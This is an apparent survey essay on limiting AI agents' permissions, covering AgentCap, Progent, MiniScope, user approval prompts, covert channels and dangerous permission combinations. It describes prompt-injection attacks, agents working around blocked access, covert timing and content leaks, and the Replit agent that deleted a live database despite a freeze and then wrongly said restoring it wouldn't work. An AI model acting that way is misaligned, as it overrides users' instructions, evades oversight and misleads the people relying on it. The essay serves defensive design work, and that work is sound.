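An agent that varies from run to run will sometimes reach a limit that nobody expected it to reach. It may then stop, ask for access, try the same call again or look for another route. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system with four ways to handle this. The agent can ask the user for permission or suggest a way to do without it. A language model can also work out which permission is missing, and the system then either asks the user to approve it or grants it automatically. Automatic granting is the riskiest option, because planted text could mislead the model that grants access as well as the agent.

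Davidovich and colleagues measured what happens when nobody explains the refusal. They gave 12 coding agents 89 command-line tasks under three levels of restriction. The strictest level allowed connections only to listed sites, made most of the disk read-only and withheld administrator rights. The agents saw only ordinary error messages. The researchers confirmed that 82 of the tasks still had a solution under these restrictions, and runs of those tasks ended as follows:

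| Outcome | No restrictions | Strictest restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The agents seldom gave up when a connection was blocked. Runs with at least one blocked connection had 10.5 on average. In a closer study of two tasks, the restrictions roughly tripled the median cost of a run. After reading all 200 restricted runs, the researchers attributed the increase almost entirely to workarounds, such as building a tool from source because the agent couldn't install it normally.

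Such persistence is useful when the workaround is legitimate. But an agent that tries many routes is also more likely to find one that the policy should have blocked, even if nobody is attacking the agent.

Explaining refusals reduces pointless retries. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested five models with a monitor that refused calls, with and without stating which requirement was missing. Explanations reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. The share of refused actions that an agent later completed properly, such as by getting the user's confirmation, rose from 5.5% to 9.1%, so agents still failed to recover from most refusals.

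Even a retry that looks harmless may need fresh permission. In a case from *NOMOS* (2026), a user confirms a flight booking, and the first attempt fails because of a formatting error. The agent tries again without telling the user, and the monitor blocks the retry because the first attempt used up the confirmation. Without this rule, an agent could change the booking a little with each retry until it no longer matched what the user approved.

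Agents seem to respect a refusal from the user. In the 268 *DelegationBench* (2026) test conversations where a model asked permission for an action and the user said no, the model never took the action. But this result is statistically compatible with models ignoring up to 1.4% of refusals, so software outside the model still needs to enforce the user's answer.

### When refusals count against the agent

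AgentCap treats refusals as possible signs of an attack. Each agent has a trust score t between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.8. By default, the score changes as follows:

- After a normal outcome: t′ = t + 0.01(1 − t)
- After an anomaly: t′ = 0.7t

Every refusal by AgentCap counts as an anomaly, as does any completed call that the surrounding software marks as abnormal. Three anomalies in a row have these effects:

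| Anomalies | Trust score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | Normal access |
| 1 | 0.56 | No new payment tokens under the example banking policy |
| 2 | 0.39 | The agent loses its write access |
| 3 | 0.27 | The agent loses all access, and AgentCap isolates it |

The effect of a single anomaly follows from the banking policy described earlier, which requires a score of at least 0.8 for a payment. That is also the starting score, so one refusal is enough to stop payments. Recovery is slow because each normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. To get from 0.56 back to 0.8, an agent needs n normal outcomes, where:

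1 − 0.44 × 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.8

The smallest such n is 79.

A harmless agent could easily lose its access this way. Suppose the policy requires the agent to check the balance before paying a bill, but the agent tries to pay first. AgentCap refuses the call, and refuses again when the agent repeats it. The agent then checks the balance but takes the recipient's account number from an untrusted invoice, so AgentCap refuses a third time. The agent has now lost all its access, although no money has moved. An agent that retried as often as those in the blocked-connection runs would lose its access well before it stopped retrying.

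Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao want the score to detect an agent that is probing the policy for gaps. This is sensible because a misled agent might eventually find a harmful call that the policy allows. But a count of refusals can't distinguish probing from confusion, and the refused calls did no damage. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) makes the related objection that authority shouldn't be raised or lowered on a single scale. For example, a mistake about an account number is weak evidence about whether an agent should still be able to read a calendar.

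Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested 23 configurations of the trust score, changing one setting at a time. AgentCap isolated the agent after 1 to 10 anomalies, depending mainly on how much each one lowered the score, and allowed the legitimate request in every trial. An operator can therefore control how quickly repeated anomalies lead to isolation.

The trials provide little evidence about harmless but erratic agents, because each included only one legitimate request. Measuring how often such an agent would lose its access would require long runs that mix ordinary work with occasional mistakes. Raising the recovery rate from 0.005 to 0.05 did not change when isolation occurred, which suggests that the anomalies came too close together for recovery to matter.

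Their larger tests measure some of the loss of utility on ordinary tasks, but not the part due to the trust score. On tasks without attacks, AgentCap lowered utility on AgentDojo by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark, the drops were 11.7 and 5.9 points. Each figure comes from a single run of the test set per condition, so the smaller drops may be partly due to chance. Bjarnason and colleagues saw differences of that size between repeated runs of the same agent, though on a different benchmark.

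## Who should write the limits

AgentCap blocks whatever its policy doesn't allow, so how well it protects users and how much useful work it prevents both depend on who wrote that policy and what they knew. Developers can write the limits before anyone uses the agent, but they have to guess what users will ask for. A language model can derive limits from each request, but it may misinterpret the request or be misled by text it processes later. Users can also approve actions as they arise. They know what they want, but may not look closely at what they are approving.

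### Policies written in advance

People can review and test a policy written in advance before an attacker can influence it. Software can also check it for mistakes. AgentCap includes an analyser that examines every pair of permissions an agent might hold at the same time. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, the analyser found that no agent could hold both access to sensitive data and a way to send messages outside the company. It also found that no agent could ever delete a customer's record, because the rules on which permissions an agent must already hold conflicted with the rules on which permissions it must not combine.

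The analyser finds rules that conflict, but it can't tell whether a rule matches what the company wants. A harder problem is that one policy has to serve every request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses email as an example. An agent needs to send email when the user asks it to update a colleague. If it can also send email when she asks for a summary of her unread messages, a planted instruction can make it send her data to a stranger. A single policy has to leave the tool available for both requests, unless it can restrict the recipient in some other way.

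A fixed policy therefore works best for an agent with a narrow job, such as the nightly reconciliation agent. When setting limits for a general assistant, it helps to know what the user has just asked for.

### Progent's rules for each request

Progent has a language model write a new policy for each request. An ordinary program then checks every tool call against that policy without using a model.

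A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet stated conditions. The conditions can compare numbers, check for a value in a list, check a list's length or match a text pattern. For example, a rule might allow the tool that posts to Slack, a workplace messaging service, only when the recipient is "alice". Each rule also specifies whether Progent responds to a blocked call by stopping the agent, asking the user or returning an error message so that the agent can try something else.

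Progent checks a call in three steps:

1. It collects the rules for that tool and puts those that forbid calls first.
2. It follows the first rule whose conditions the call meets.
3. If the call meets the conditions of no rule, Progent blocks it.

The model writes the initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything else. This is often not enough. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email titled "TODOs for the week". Nobody can tell which tools the agent will need until it opens the email. The email contains a request to summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary to her own Slack account. One of those messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker.

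| Point in the task | Change the model proposes | Progent's response |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Allow one search, for that email | Accepts it as the initial policy |
| After the to-do email | Also allow reading messages, looking up the user's Slack details and posting to Slack | Asks for approval |
| After the lookup | Allow Slack posts only to the user's own account | Applies it automatically |
| After the planted instruction | Also allow sending email, if the text misleads the model | Asks for approval |

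After each tool call, a model first decides whether the policy might need to change. It sees the request and the call but not the result, so planted text in the result can't influence this decision. A model reads the result and writes a new version of the policy only if the answer is yes.

Developers, companies and users can add fixed rules that take priority over any the model writes. For example, a company could forbid payments above a certain amount and let the model decide the rest.

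With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and Shi and colleagues report that it preserved utility. The initial policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules written before the agent had read anything hostile. On ASB, another prompt-injection benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures there involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Rules the researchers wrote by hand, using their knowledge of which tools to trust, stopped these attacks too.

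### Whether hostile text can loosen the policy

The weak point is the model that reads tool results and then rewrites the rules. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) examine an earlier version of Progent and object that its safety depends on this model ignoring malicious instructions in those results. If the model follows them, its update can relax the limits meant to contain the attack. Villa and colleagues recommend having a separate model evaluate each update in isolation from the agent.

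The current version of Progent uses a mathematical check instead. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If there is none, the update only narrows the agent's access and takes effect without approval. Otherwise, it expands access and needs approval. Cloudflare's Trust Ratchet is similar, but it doesn't let an approver expand access in the middle of a task.

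This answers the objection for silent changes, because even a completely fooled model can't add a permission on its own. But the decision now depends on the approver, which may be a person, a set of rules or a setting that approves everything.

Shi and colleagues' main tests used the last of these, to represent a careless user. The solver therefore prevented nothing in those tests, and the 1.0% attack success rate reflects how well GPT-4o resisted the planted text when it wrote the rules. In further tests, attackers addressed the policy writer directly, for example by telling it to allow all tools, and attack success rose only slightly. This is encouraging evidence about the model, but it does not test the mathematical guarantee.

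The researchers also compared different approvers. Among the automatic settings, refusing every expansion let the fewest attacks succeed. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. However, the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients and would reject a malicious address. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have few updates to examine.

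An update that only narrows access can still be wrong. In the Slack example, the policy briefly allows posts to anyone. If an attacker could alter the lookup result, the model might restrict posts to the attacker's account. The solver would accept this update because the earlier policy already allowed posts to that account.

### Hand-written and generated policies on AgentDojo

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared the two approaches. They wrote AgentCap's policies by hand, one for each area of AgentDojo, then ran AgentCap and Progent's published software on the same 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones. They also tested AgentCap on InjecAgent's 1,054 attacks and on 51 attack-free tasks they built from that benchmark.

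| Benchmark and model | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success with AgentCap | Fall in utility without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Utility under attack barely changed on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o it rose from 73.6% to 74.9%, and with GPT-5.4 it fell from 75.7% to 75.0%. On InjecAgent it fell by 11.9 points with GPT-4o and 7.6 points with GPT-5.4.

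In the comparison Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe in detail, agents using Progent completed 68.0% of ordinary tasks, while those using AgentCap completed 78.4%. On attacked tasks, agents completed 59.6% with Progent and 74.9% with AgentCap. AgentCap also had the lower attack success rate. The researchers explain that Progent's generated rules often allowed only the argument values the model had anticipated from the request, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. AgentCap accepts any value that trusted context supports, even if no one anticipated it.

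The comparison has several weaknesses. The gap on ordinary tasks is ten tasks out of 97, from a single run of each system. AgentCap's designers ran the test, and Progent's designers had found little loss of utility in their own test. Both models are older than those now in use, and a newer model might write better rules.

The most important weakness is that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote their policies after reading the descriptions of the benchmark's tasks. To avoid tailoring the policies to the attacks, they finished them before the test runs, left them unchanged afterwards and included no rules that matched particular planted texts. But a developer rarely has a list of everything users will request. The results show that hand-written rules can be better than generated ones when the person writing them knows the tasks. That condition is realistic for a reconciliation agent but much less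 so for a personal assistant.

### MiniScope calculates the permissions

A model can also propose actions and leave the choice of permissions to ordinary software. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this with OAuth scopes. The agent submits a plan of tool calls, and MiniScope calculates the least access the plan requires.

MiniScope builds a hierarchy of scopes from each service's public documentation, which lists the scopes that permit each operation. It places scope s below scope t if t permits everything that s permits and more. This is more reliable than going by the scopes' names. In Google Calendar, for example, the scope for reading public events permits more operations than the scope for reading events, even though its name sounds narrower.

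Picking the lowest scope for each operation doesn't always give the least access overall, because the hierarchy has several branches. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations have more than one route through it. MiniScope therefore treats the choice as an optimisation problem. Let x(s) be 1 if it chooses scope s and 0 if it doesn't. It then finds the choice that minimises:

Σ cost(s) · x(s)

on condition that, for every call in the plan, it chooses at least one scope that permits the call. The cost of a scope depends on how many operations it allows. If the agent already holds some scopes, MiniScope keeps them and looks for the cheapest addition.

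The answer depends on how MiniScope measures cost. Counting operations treats deleting a file as no worse than reading one, so a developer may prefer another measure, which the design allows. Xu notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is only one best choice.

After MiniScope works out which scopes the agent's plan needs, it asks the user to approve any new ones for a single use, for the session or permanently. A checker outside the agent then compares each call with the approved scopes and adds the user's real credentials only if the call is allowed. Suppose a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope asks for full access to the mailbox. The user can see that a reply shouldn't need this access and refuse.

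Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with language models that chose the scopes, on model-written requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. Proprietary models matched the solver 70% to 83% of the time, and open-source models 20% to 34%. On tasks that involved several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed 1.12 times as many operations as the solver's on average, and Qwen3-30B's allowed 2.19 times. The comparison counts the solver's answer as correct by definition, but finding the least permissive set of scopes is an exact calculation, so a solver should be better at it than a language model.

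MiniScope also found that four of ChatGPT's deployed connectors and two of Claude's requested more access than their listed functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, listed only reading as a function but requested permission to change and delete messages. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the time an agent took.

MiniScope can't make a scope narrower than the service defined it. As Sharma and colleagues pointed out, a scope restricts the operation but not its arguments. Permission to post on Slack usually allows messages to anyone in the workspace, so MiniScope wouldn't stop a planted instruction from changing the recipient. It also calculates access from the agent's plan rather than from what the user wants, so if planted text has already changed the plan, only the user's answer to the permission prompt protects her.

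### What happens when users approve each action

The argument for asking the user is that only she can answer some questions. In an incident at Anthropic, a user told an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a software project. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on her own computer. Nobody writing a policy in advance could have known which she meant, but the system could have prompted her to specify.

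Users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands were probably safe. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention when reviewing a plan for a whole task, but people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to security, such as wanting a different design.

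An experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of testers refused when the command appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

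Habituation, in which people stop examining a prompt they have seen many times, would produce this decline. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through fastest from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment where a mistake would have no consequences for them, and Anthropic was using the study to support replacing the prompts.

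Even with these reservations, the early figure is more worrying than the decline, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six dangerous commands. Showing fewer prompts might prevent some habituation, but it wouldn't make a person recognise a dangerous command.

Users who get too many prompts also reduce the number themselves, in effect writing their own policy, which tends to be loose and is often unsafe. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node program, which can do almost anything the shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

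Sandboxing is a safer way to reduce approval prompts, because the agent needs approval only to go outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Cursor, which makes a coding editor, found that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The figures measure different things in different products, and neither shows whether users examine the remaining prompts more carefully.

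MiniScope reduces approval prompts by grouping operations under one scope. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests led to a prompt, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. A security-conscious user saw a quarter as many prompts as with separate approval for each operation. A user who always chose permanent approval soon saw no prompts, but by then the agent had permanent access to everything it had needed.

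In Anthropic's "auto mode", a model decides whether to approve the agent's actions. This classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results, so neither can influence its decision. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the testers. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real work at Anthropic. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

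The classifier did far better than the testers, but it is a filter that usually works, so it has the weakness described in the previous section. It makes much more sense as an approver for actions inside limits that other software enforces than as the only limit. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Revising the limits from recorded activity

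Silverlock would save human judgement for decisions that apply to many runs. In Cloudflare's model, people approve a template once for each kind of task, and the software enforces it on every run. A person may still have to approve a high-risk action, but only one that the template already covers. The number of policies to review depends on how many kinds of task a company has, not on how often its agents run.

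The first version of a template will probably be wrong somewhere, so a process called the Grant Review Loop compares it with what agents did. The evidence comes from the components that enforce the limits, because planted text could distort the agent's own account. If a permission goes unused across many successful runs, the process suggests removing it. If runs keep failing after the same refusal, it may suggest allowing the refused action, provided the task's definition and the resource's owner support this.

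Silverlock warns that both kinds of evidence can mislead. An unused permission may be needed for a rare recovery path. For example, two months of records might show that the reconciliation agent never used its access to the support service, yet removing that access would cause a failure on the first night the agent needed it.

An attacker can also make a forbidden action look routine by getting the agent to attempt it repeatedly. Someone who can write to the ledgers could plant the same instruction every night, so that the agent keeps trying to send the accounts to the support service. The record would then show a regular request that the system always refuses. If the agent also failed to finish its work on those nights, the refusals would seem to be the cause.

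For these reasons, the process only recommends policy changes. It attaches the evidence, the person responsible for the policy decides, and any approved change applies only to future tasks. An attacker who makes an action look routine therefore gains nothing in the current run, but could gain access on every later run if the reviewer approves the change. The reviewer has to ask why the agent requested the access, because a count of refusals can't show that.

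## What an agent can still do within its limits

A reviewer can read a template to see an agent's permissions, which are what it may access. The agent's authority, in Miller and Shapiro's sense, also includes what it can cause through other programs.

There are two ways to estimate a program's authority. The cautious way looks only at which programs can reach which others, and assumes that each will pass on whatever it can. The other way also considers how the programs behave. Suppose an agent can write to a folder, and a backup program reads that folder and can write anywhere on the disk. On the cautious estimate, the agent might be able to change any file. But if we know that the backup program only copies files and never runs them, the agent can only add files to the backup. The estimate based on behaviour is more useful, but it will be wrong if the backup program has a bug or somebody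 changes it.

### Files that other programs trust

The risk is greater when another program uses a file as settings or runs it as code, as Git does with its hooks. The agent and the program both stay within their permissions, yet the agent has influenced something outside its limits. The Cloud Security Alliance calls this flaw a "trust handoff", according to InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026).

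Anthropic warns Claude Code users about allowing writes to shell startup files and to folders that hold programs or system settings, because other users and processes may run what the agent put there. Codex uses a list of protected files, but such a list is complete only if somebody knows every program that reads from the workspace, and installing a new development tool can make it incomplete.

It is safer to run programs that use the agent's files inside the sandbox, so that they have no access the agent lacks. Some programs need more access, such as one that releases finished software to customers. A person or a separate check then has to examine the agent's files before the program uses them.

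### The confinement problem

An agent can also leak data it is allowed to read. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the general case, in which a customer wants to use a program without letting it pass her data to its owner. Unlike wrong answers, a leak usually leaves her with no evidence.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds, each of which has a counterpart in agents:

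| Channel | Lampson's example | A similar leak by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The service writes to a file that its owner can read | Copying data into a shared document |
| Legitimate | The service encodes data in its bill | Hiding data in a report it is supposed to send |
| Covert | The service varies its load on the computer, and another program measures the slowdown | Varying the delay between permitted calls |

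Under a rule Lampson called transitivity, if a confined program calls another program, the customer must either trust that program or confine it too. He considered it impractical to forbid the service to call any other program, which would be the simplest solution.

From 1984, a series of papers argued that capability systems can't confine information. Boebert's version used military clearances, where someone cleared for "secret" may send information to someone cleared for "top secret", but nothing may flow back. Suppose Q has secret clearance and the system gives him a channel to Bond, who has top-secret clearance. Capabilities can travel in messages, so Q sends Bond a capability for writing to something that Q can read. Bond can now send top-secret information to Q.

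Miller and Shapiro replied in 2003 with an arrangement that defeats this attack. In their example, Cassie wants to use a calculator program from Max, whom she doesn't trust:

1. Max gives Cassie the program's code, packaged in a "factory" that can create running copies of it.
2. Cassie's system accepts the factory only if it has a mark that a trusted tool applies. The mark guarantees that the factory contains code and no capabilities.
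3. Cassie uses the factory to create two programs, Q and Bond. Each starts with only the capabilities she supplies, so neither can contact Max or the other without her permission.
4. She connects them with a "data diode", a small program that stores one whole number. Q gets a capability to write the number, and Bond gets one to read it.
5. If Q tries to send a capability through the diode, the diode rejects it because it isn't a whole number. Bond can't write to the diode at all.

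The reply is convincing. Boebert considers only which programs can reach which others, and so has to assume that the diode might pass on a capability, but Cassie can rule this out because she knows the diode's code. Some agent designs have a similar structure. In APPA, for example, a temporary copy of an agent can read protected data but can return only an answer in a fixed form.

However, the arrangement works only for programs Cassie creates herself. If Max offered his calculator on a website, she couldn't tell what else it was connected to. Most users of AI agents have the same problem, because the language model runs on another company's servers. TACIT avoids it by never sending wrapped secrets to the hosted model.

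### Covert channels

Miller and Shapiro also deliberately leave out covert channels. Bond can't write to the diode, but he could signal Q by using the processor heavily at some moments and lightly at others. Q could read the message from the speed of its own work. Lampson points out that a suitable code makes even a very noisy channel of this kind reliable, though perhaps very slow.

An agent that has read a secret could leak it by varying the delay before each call to a permitted service. The monitor would allow every call, but whoever runs the service could decode the secret from the delays.

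To close such a channel, the system has to control the timing itself, for example by making every call wait until a fixed moment. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, a 1975 paper by Steven Lipner concluded that closing covert channels seems to slow a system unreasonably, while closing the other two kinds adds little overhead.

Lampson's cheaper alternative is to limit how much a channel can carry. A handle's call budget does this as a side effect. If an agent may make n calls, and an observer can distinguish k different delays before each one, the delays can carry about:

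n × log₂(k) bits

With 20 calls and four distinguishable delays, that is 40 bits, enough for a random six-character password but not for a contract.

An agent can usually leak far more through the content of its calls than through their timing. A single search query of 100 freely chosen characters can carry over 600 bits. Even a fixed-format report with one of four statuses and three six-digit totals can carry about 62 bits if the agent chooses the values. Lampson's remedy for legitimate channels is to let the customer determine what goes into them. In the fixed-format example, trusted software would calculate the totals from the accounts, leaving the agent nothing to choose. Covert channels are therefore mainly a concern for agents that handle short, valuable secrets such as keys, and only after someone has closed the easier routes.

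### What an approved service adds

Lampson's transitivity rule also applies to the online services a sandbox allows. A user can rarely confine another organisation's server, so approving that server means trusting it. InfoQ, reporting on GitLab's analysis, likewise warns that a list of approved addresses isn't a trust boundary.

A service that works as intended can still extend an agent's reach, as GitHub did in the credential proxy example. Docker's sandbox documentation warns that allowing any broad domain with content from other users poses the same risk.

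Local services can further extend what a sandboxed agent can do. Docker, for example, runs containers and accepts requests through a socket on the user's computer. Anthropic warns that giving a sandboxed agent access to that socket effectively gives it access to the whole host system, because Docker has that access.

An agent can also use a service's connections if the service has a security flaw. Suppose a sandbox allows three services, and each can connect to 40 internal systems. On Miller and Shapiro's cautious estimate, the agent might reach up to 123 systems, counting the three services. The real number is much lower if the services do only what they should, but a flaw in any of them could raise it.

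InfoQ recommends allowing as few services as possible and having sensitive systems check every request themselves, even when it comes from a trusted development environment. A server that stores only the packages a project needs and has no outside connections gives an agent much less authority than one that fetches any package from the internet on request.

### Dangerous combinations

Two permissions can each be harmless alone but dangerous together. An agent can leak private email only if it can both read the email and send information out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, adds exposure to untrusted content as a third condition, because an attacker needs a way to give the agent instructions. He warns that MCP encourages users to combine tools from different sources, which makes it easy to meet all three conditions by accident. A single tool can also meet all three,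 as GitHub's MCP server did. It could read public reports that anyone can file, read private code, and propose changes in public.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's because it also covers harm that doesn't involve sending data out, such as deleting files. The rule excludes some popular products. Meta gives the example of an assistant that reads new email from various senders, searches the existing inbox and sends replies. It would have to give up some of this to follow the rule, for instance by leaving the user to send each reply.

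GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* proposes splitting permissions between two agents. When a stranger proposes a change to a project's code, a reader agent writes an analysis of it, and a writer agent posts a comment based on that analysis. GitLab accepts that an attack may spoil the analysis, but says the separation stops malicious instructions from spreading.

The reader can't post and the writer can't open the code, but together they can publish anything the reader can see. In GitLab's example, the reader can open other files, so a misled reader could include a secret from one of them in its analysis, and the writer might post it. A channel as narrow as Cassie's diode would prevent most such leaks, but it couldn't carry a useful code review.

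AgentCap's analyser checks a policy for dangerous pairs of capabilities. A policy with n capabilities has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the customer-service policy, with eight, has 28. It found that the rules prohibited six of them.

Deleting a customer's record can become impossible if, for example, one rule requires an agent to have access to the record before deleting it and another forbids holding the access and deletion permissions together. Each rule looks sensible alone, so a person could easily miss the conflict. After Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao corrected a similar fault in their banking policy, the analyser checked all 55 pairs of the policy's 11 capabilities. It found nine prohibited pairs and confirmed that the agent could still carry out all six listed workflows.

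Meta's rule is awkward to express as bans on pairs of permissions. AgentCap converts a ban on holding all three groups of permissions into a ban on each pair, so an agent could hold only one group, whereas Meta would allow any two. These bans may also fail to prevent leaks if they cover only permissions that are still valid. An agent could read a private record, wait for its access to expire, and then get permission to send a message while the text is still in its conversation. Cloudflare's model avoids this by permanently removing outside channels once an agent reads protected data.

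Repeating one harmless action can also cause harm. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers, includes this in "side-effect amplification", its term for harmless actions that add up to a harmful chain. For example, an agent limited to $500 per payment can still send $10,000 in 20 payments unless the total is also limited.

### The attacks that got past AgentCap

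Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao sort the attacks that succeeded against AgentCap with GPT-4o into three groups:

- Harmful text: the attacker wanted the agent to say something, not to call a tool.
- Unprotected arguments: the attacker chose a value that the policy didn't require to come from a trusted source.
- Unlabelled fields: the policy protected the argument, but the attacker's value arrived in a field that nobody had marked as untrusted.

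Harmful text in a hotel review, for example, can persuade an agent to recommend a bad hotel. The agent makes no forbidden call, so a monitor between the agent and its tools has nothing to block. If the user then books the hotel with her own access, the agent has had an effect through her.

A policy might check only a payment's recipient, leaving the date unprotected, or mark only a bank transaction's message as untrusted, leaving the sender's name unlabelled. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao attribute both kinds of failure to gaps in the policy, not its enforcement, and suggest extending the analyser to find them. They don't report how many attacks fell into each group, so it is unclear how much a better policy would help.

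No attack succeeded with GPT-5.4, but it presumably ran under the same incomplete policies as GPT-4o, since the researchers had finalized the policies before the tests. The attacks that exploited gaps in those policies with GPT-4o may have failed because the newer model didn't follow the attackers' instructions.

### Authorised but unwanted

An agent can also do harm within its limits when nobody is attacking it. Fortune (2025) reported in July that a coding agent from the software company Replit had deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was testing the agent. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval.

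The agent apparently had valid access to the database, since Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones. The database's access controls would therefore have permitted the deletion, although Lemkin had forbidden it. The freeze was evidently only an instruction to the model, not a rule enforced by software. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential may allow access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised there.

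Any of the four approaches to limiting agents could have prevented the deletion, but only under certain conditions:

| Where the limit is | It would have prevented the deletion if |
|---|---|
| Handle | The agent had a handle only to a development copy, or a read-only handle to the live database |
| Operating system | The sandbox had blocked all connections to the live database |
| Check on each call | The policy had forbidden changes during the freeze, and every database command had gone through the check |
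| Language | The library had given the agent's code no way to change live data |

Handles fit this case best, and Replit's separation of databases has much the same effect. A sandbox would be too coarse if the agent needed to read live data, because reading and deleting can use the same connection. A check on each call could enforce a temporary freeze without removing the agent's other access, but it would have to recognise every command that changes data. Checking where arguments came from wouldn't have helped, because no attacker supplied them. TACIT's protection of secrets wouldn't have helped either, because deleting a database doesn't reveal anything.

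All four approaches assume that somebody identified the live database and turned Lemkin's instruction into a rule that software could enforce. They also assume that the agent had no other route to the database, such as a password in a settings file.

Some agents need to change live data, and no rule will anticipate every mistake they could make. Chen and colleagues compare an agent to a partly trusted human delegate, whose employer limits what they can do and prepares to recover when something goes wrong. Lemkin recovered his data, although the agent had told him that restoring it wouldn't work. No restriction on tools could have blocked that false statement, which could have made the loss permanent if he had believed it. Backups protect against this kind of loss only if the agent can't access them.
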